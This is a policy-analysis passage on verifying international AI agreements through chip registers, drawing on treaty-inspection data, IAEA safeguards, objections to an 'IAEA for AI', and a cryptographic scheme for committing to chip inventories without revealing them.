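During a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. An institution provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases under multilateral treaties but only 4.9 per cent under bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspected each other. The researchers see this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectorate, since mutual inspections are harder to manage among dozens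 of governments than between two.

The data support that conclusion less firmly than the wording suggests. The percentages fit a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms. Institutions supplied inspectors for three of the bilateral mechanisms and 18 of the multilateral ones, which is fewer than half even of the multilateral group. The database records what treaties provided for, so it can't show which inspectors were better at catching cheating. If the United States and China made an agreement between themselves, the bilateral precedent would point to mutual inspection. For thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

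Two other findings are more relevant to chips. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties. Only bilateral treaties protected satellites and other national intelligence methods, with ten clauses forbidding interference and seven forbidding concealment. A multilateral chip treaty should copy those clauses, because intelligence agencies found most of the hidden nuclear sites. Roofing over cooling towers to hide them from satellites would then breach the treaty, even before anyone knew what was inside.

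Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, separate from the IAEA, that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly above an agreed level would automatically trigger an inspection, because governments have been reluctant to request inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would address the kind of delay that followed the finding against Iran. However, a low threshold would mean frequent inspections for honest companies, and if governments can adjust the threshold, they can postpone difficult cases by raising it.

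The draft agreement on superintelligence relies more on the power of the United States and China than on neutrality. The two countries would form an Executive Council that could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Intelligence agencies and national police would find existing chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored data centres until tamper-resistant features in the chips could replace some of their work. The United States and China could also each verify the other's compliance independently.

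That last provision makes up for a weakness in the council. If both members have to agree before it finds a breach, it will never find either of them guilty. A government with its own evidence can still act on it by leaving the agreement or imposing sanctions. Smaller States have no such protection, and under the draft some would join the agreement under economic pressure, so they might reasonably see it as an arrangement by two powers to police everyone else. The draft's proponents acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

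### Krawec's mapping of the IAEA's tools

Krawec's study starts from the IAEA's verification tools rather than the institution, and sorts 24 of them by source of information: what States report, what the Agency collects itself, and everything else. For each tool, she looked for one counterpart in AI model development and another in computing hardware. She then assessed whether each counterpart was technically feasible, whether it needed several governments, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year.

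She discusses three tools in detail. She rates a public database of news, research, company announcements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because anyone with funding could build one without permission. She gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium feasibility rating, because it depends on their goodwill. She gives the lowest rating to the hardware inventory report, the only one of the three that resembles a declaration of chips, because no central body exists to demand it.

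Her ratings therefore follow how much authority each tool requires, and in these examples the easiest tool is the least useful for counting chips. The IAEA's open-source system collects new material twice a day, but analysts still have to review each item and correct its labels. A database like that might reveal a new data centre, but it can't list the serial numbers of the chips inside.

The low rating for inventory reports seems too pessimistic in one respect. A single government could require them from data centres on its own territory, as each State under safeguards accounts for its own nuclear material. These reports would not reassure a foreign government, but they would give a later treaty body something to verify. Krawec suggests starting with an international research effort on verification, perhaps within the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, before any new treaty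 body is created.

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

People use "IAEA for AI" to describe several jobs that differ greatly in difficulty. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes a body that would know where the largest data centres are, check that no processors go missing, make sure nobody carries model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit AI systems for safety. Only the checks on data centres and processors resemble nuclear accounting.

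*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argued that States need to agree on a threat before they will act together, and that nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) accepts that governments had the example of the atomic bombs when they created the IAEA and have no equivalent for AI. Concern has grown since 2023. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message (AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, 2026). This evidence is about companies and doesn't show that governments agree on the threat, which is Stewart's condition for joint action.

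His objection is strong against a worldwide treaty body, but it doesn't apply to export records. The United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022 without waiting for other governments to agree on the danger, and it can have its own reasons for checking where exported chips went.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue more broadly against the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They note that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. A State also either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the advantage from AI grows by degrees. They would rather rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as the organisation that sets rules for civil aviation. These differences are good reasons not to make one agency responsible for AI in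 general. For a chip register, they mainly mean that the threshold for counting chips is a political choice and that most declared chips will be doing harmless work.

Wasil's main warning is that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect and report but rely on governments for enforcement. In 2021 the chemical weapons body suspended some of Syria's rights, while Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil thinks such bodies are still worth having, because they give governments trusted information, and an agreement that holds for a few decades can buy time for safety research. Chips may also allow a simpler response, because manufacturers can stop selling to a company if inspectors report that it can't account for its accelerators. This needs no vote, but it works only if enough manufacturers cooperate.

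### Objections to records with checks

Stewart also objected that AI is intangible and that private companies dominate it, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* Intangibility defeats any register of models, since anyone can copy a file and leave the original in place, but chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also stress how different AI and nuclear technology are, but the difference matters less when inspectors count hardware. The IAEA already deals with private ownership, since companies run many of the reactors and fuel factories it inspects and the State answers for their reports.

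Horowitz and Kahn's argument about access is harder to answer. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and they see no such input for AI. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite the controls, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up.

Some of this argument applies more to export controls than to safeguards. A cartel fails when a forbidden buyer gets the goods, whereas IAEA inspectors routinely verify plutonium in countries that are allowed to have it, such as Japan. Similarly, a register can be accurate about the chips in Malaysia even if it doesn't keep chips out of China. But it would still omit smuggled chips and chips from a maker that doesn't participate.

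Their most damaging point for any chip register is that chips may matter less over time. If better algorithms let a developer do with 1,000 chips what now takes 10,000, inspectors could verify every large data centre and still miss the activity they cared about. The draft agreement reflects much of this concern by proposing limits on AI research as well as training. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the training threshold regularly. That helps for a while, but each reduction brings more small sites under inspection, so inspectors have to do more checks while each one gives them less useful evidence.

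AI Frontiers (2026) responds to a different objection, that a deal with China would need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. It proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead. This could start sooner than on-chip mechanisms, but it would expose much more of what the companies and governments want to keep secret.

### What holders would have to reveal

A complete ownership record would show how many chips a company has, which models they are, which buildings they are in and which customers they serve. Competitors could use it to estimate the company's plans, and thieves or a hostile air force could use the addresses to find the chips.

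The model safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to require only the minimum information it needs. The IAEA may share specific information only with its Board and with staff who need it, and may not pass it to other States. If a State considers a plant's drawings especially sensitive, inspectors can study them on the State's premises without taking copies.

The same secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to apply pressure. At the Tokai fuel factory, a campaign group applied the pressure because the IAEA could not have published the discrepancy itself. A chip authority with the same rule couldn't send its serial numbers to American prosecutors. Companies holding smuggled chips would be more willing to declare them, but export officers would lose a source of leads.

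An authority could write exceptions into the agreement before anyone files a declaration. It might publish national totals, share a serial number only when a chip is missing, and keep addresses and customer names to itself. Leaving these decisions until the first dispute would be worse, because chip holders will assume that anything they file may reach the least friendly government with access.

### Committing to a list without showing it

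With cryptography, a State can fix the contents of a declaration now and disclose them later. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed this for arms control, using North Korea as their example. A State would commit to a full list of its sites and weapons at the start, then reveal the entries in stages as negotiations and inspections progressed.

For chips, the procedure could work like this:

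1. The holder writes one entry per chip, with its serial number, model and building, and adds a long random number to each.
2. A computer turns each entry into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the entry would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the entry.
3. The computer combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains for the whole list. The holder gives this to the authority, along with the number of entries.
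4. The authority picks positions on the list at random. For each one, the holder reveals the entry, its random number and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one.
5. If the result matches, the entry was on the original list, and an inspector can go and look for the chip.

Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random number an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of 100 million possible entries in less than a second and see which ones matched.

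With 100,000 chips on the list, checking each opened entry takes only 17 other fingerprints. Opening 300 entries, as in the earlier sampling example, would reveal 0.3 per cent of the list. The holder also can't change the list after learning which chips the authority has chosen.

Like a signature, a commitment doesn't make a declaration true or complete. But if a chip turns up unexpectedly, for example in a smuggler's warehouse, the authority can ask the company that claims it to show that it was on the committed list. A company that forgot to declare the chip can't add it afterwards.

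The main drawback of hiding entries is that the authority may be unable to match a dispatch with a receipt or notice that two holders have listed the same chip. If a seller and a buyer each use their own random numbers, the same chip has two unrelated fingerprints. The two companies could agree on one random number per chip and submit matching fingerprints of the serial number alone, but somebody would have to enforce that agreement along every chain of resellers. A national authority that already has the power to demand serial numbers would do better to collect them and protect them well.

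Commitments would be most useful between rival States, where neither wants to disclose the locations of its data centres. Even there, they would mostly delay disclosure, because inspections would gradually reveal the sites. If inspectors visited a random 5 per cent of sites every quarter, they would have seen about 46 per cent after three years. Satellites can already find most of the largest data centres, so hiding their locations gains little. The numbers and models of chips inside are harder to determine from satellite images, and a State could keep those sealed for longer.
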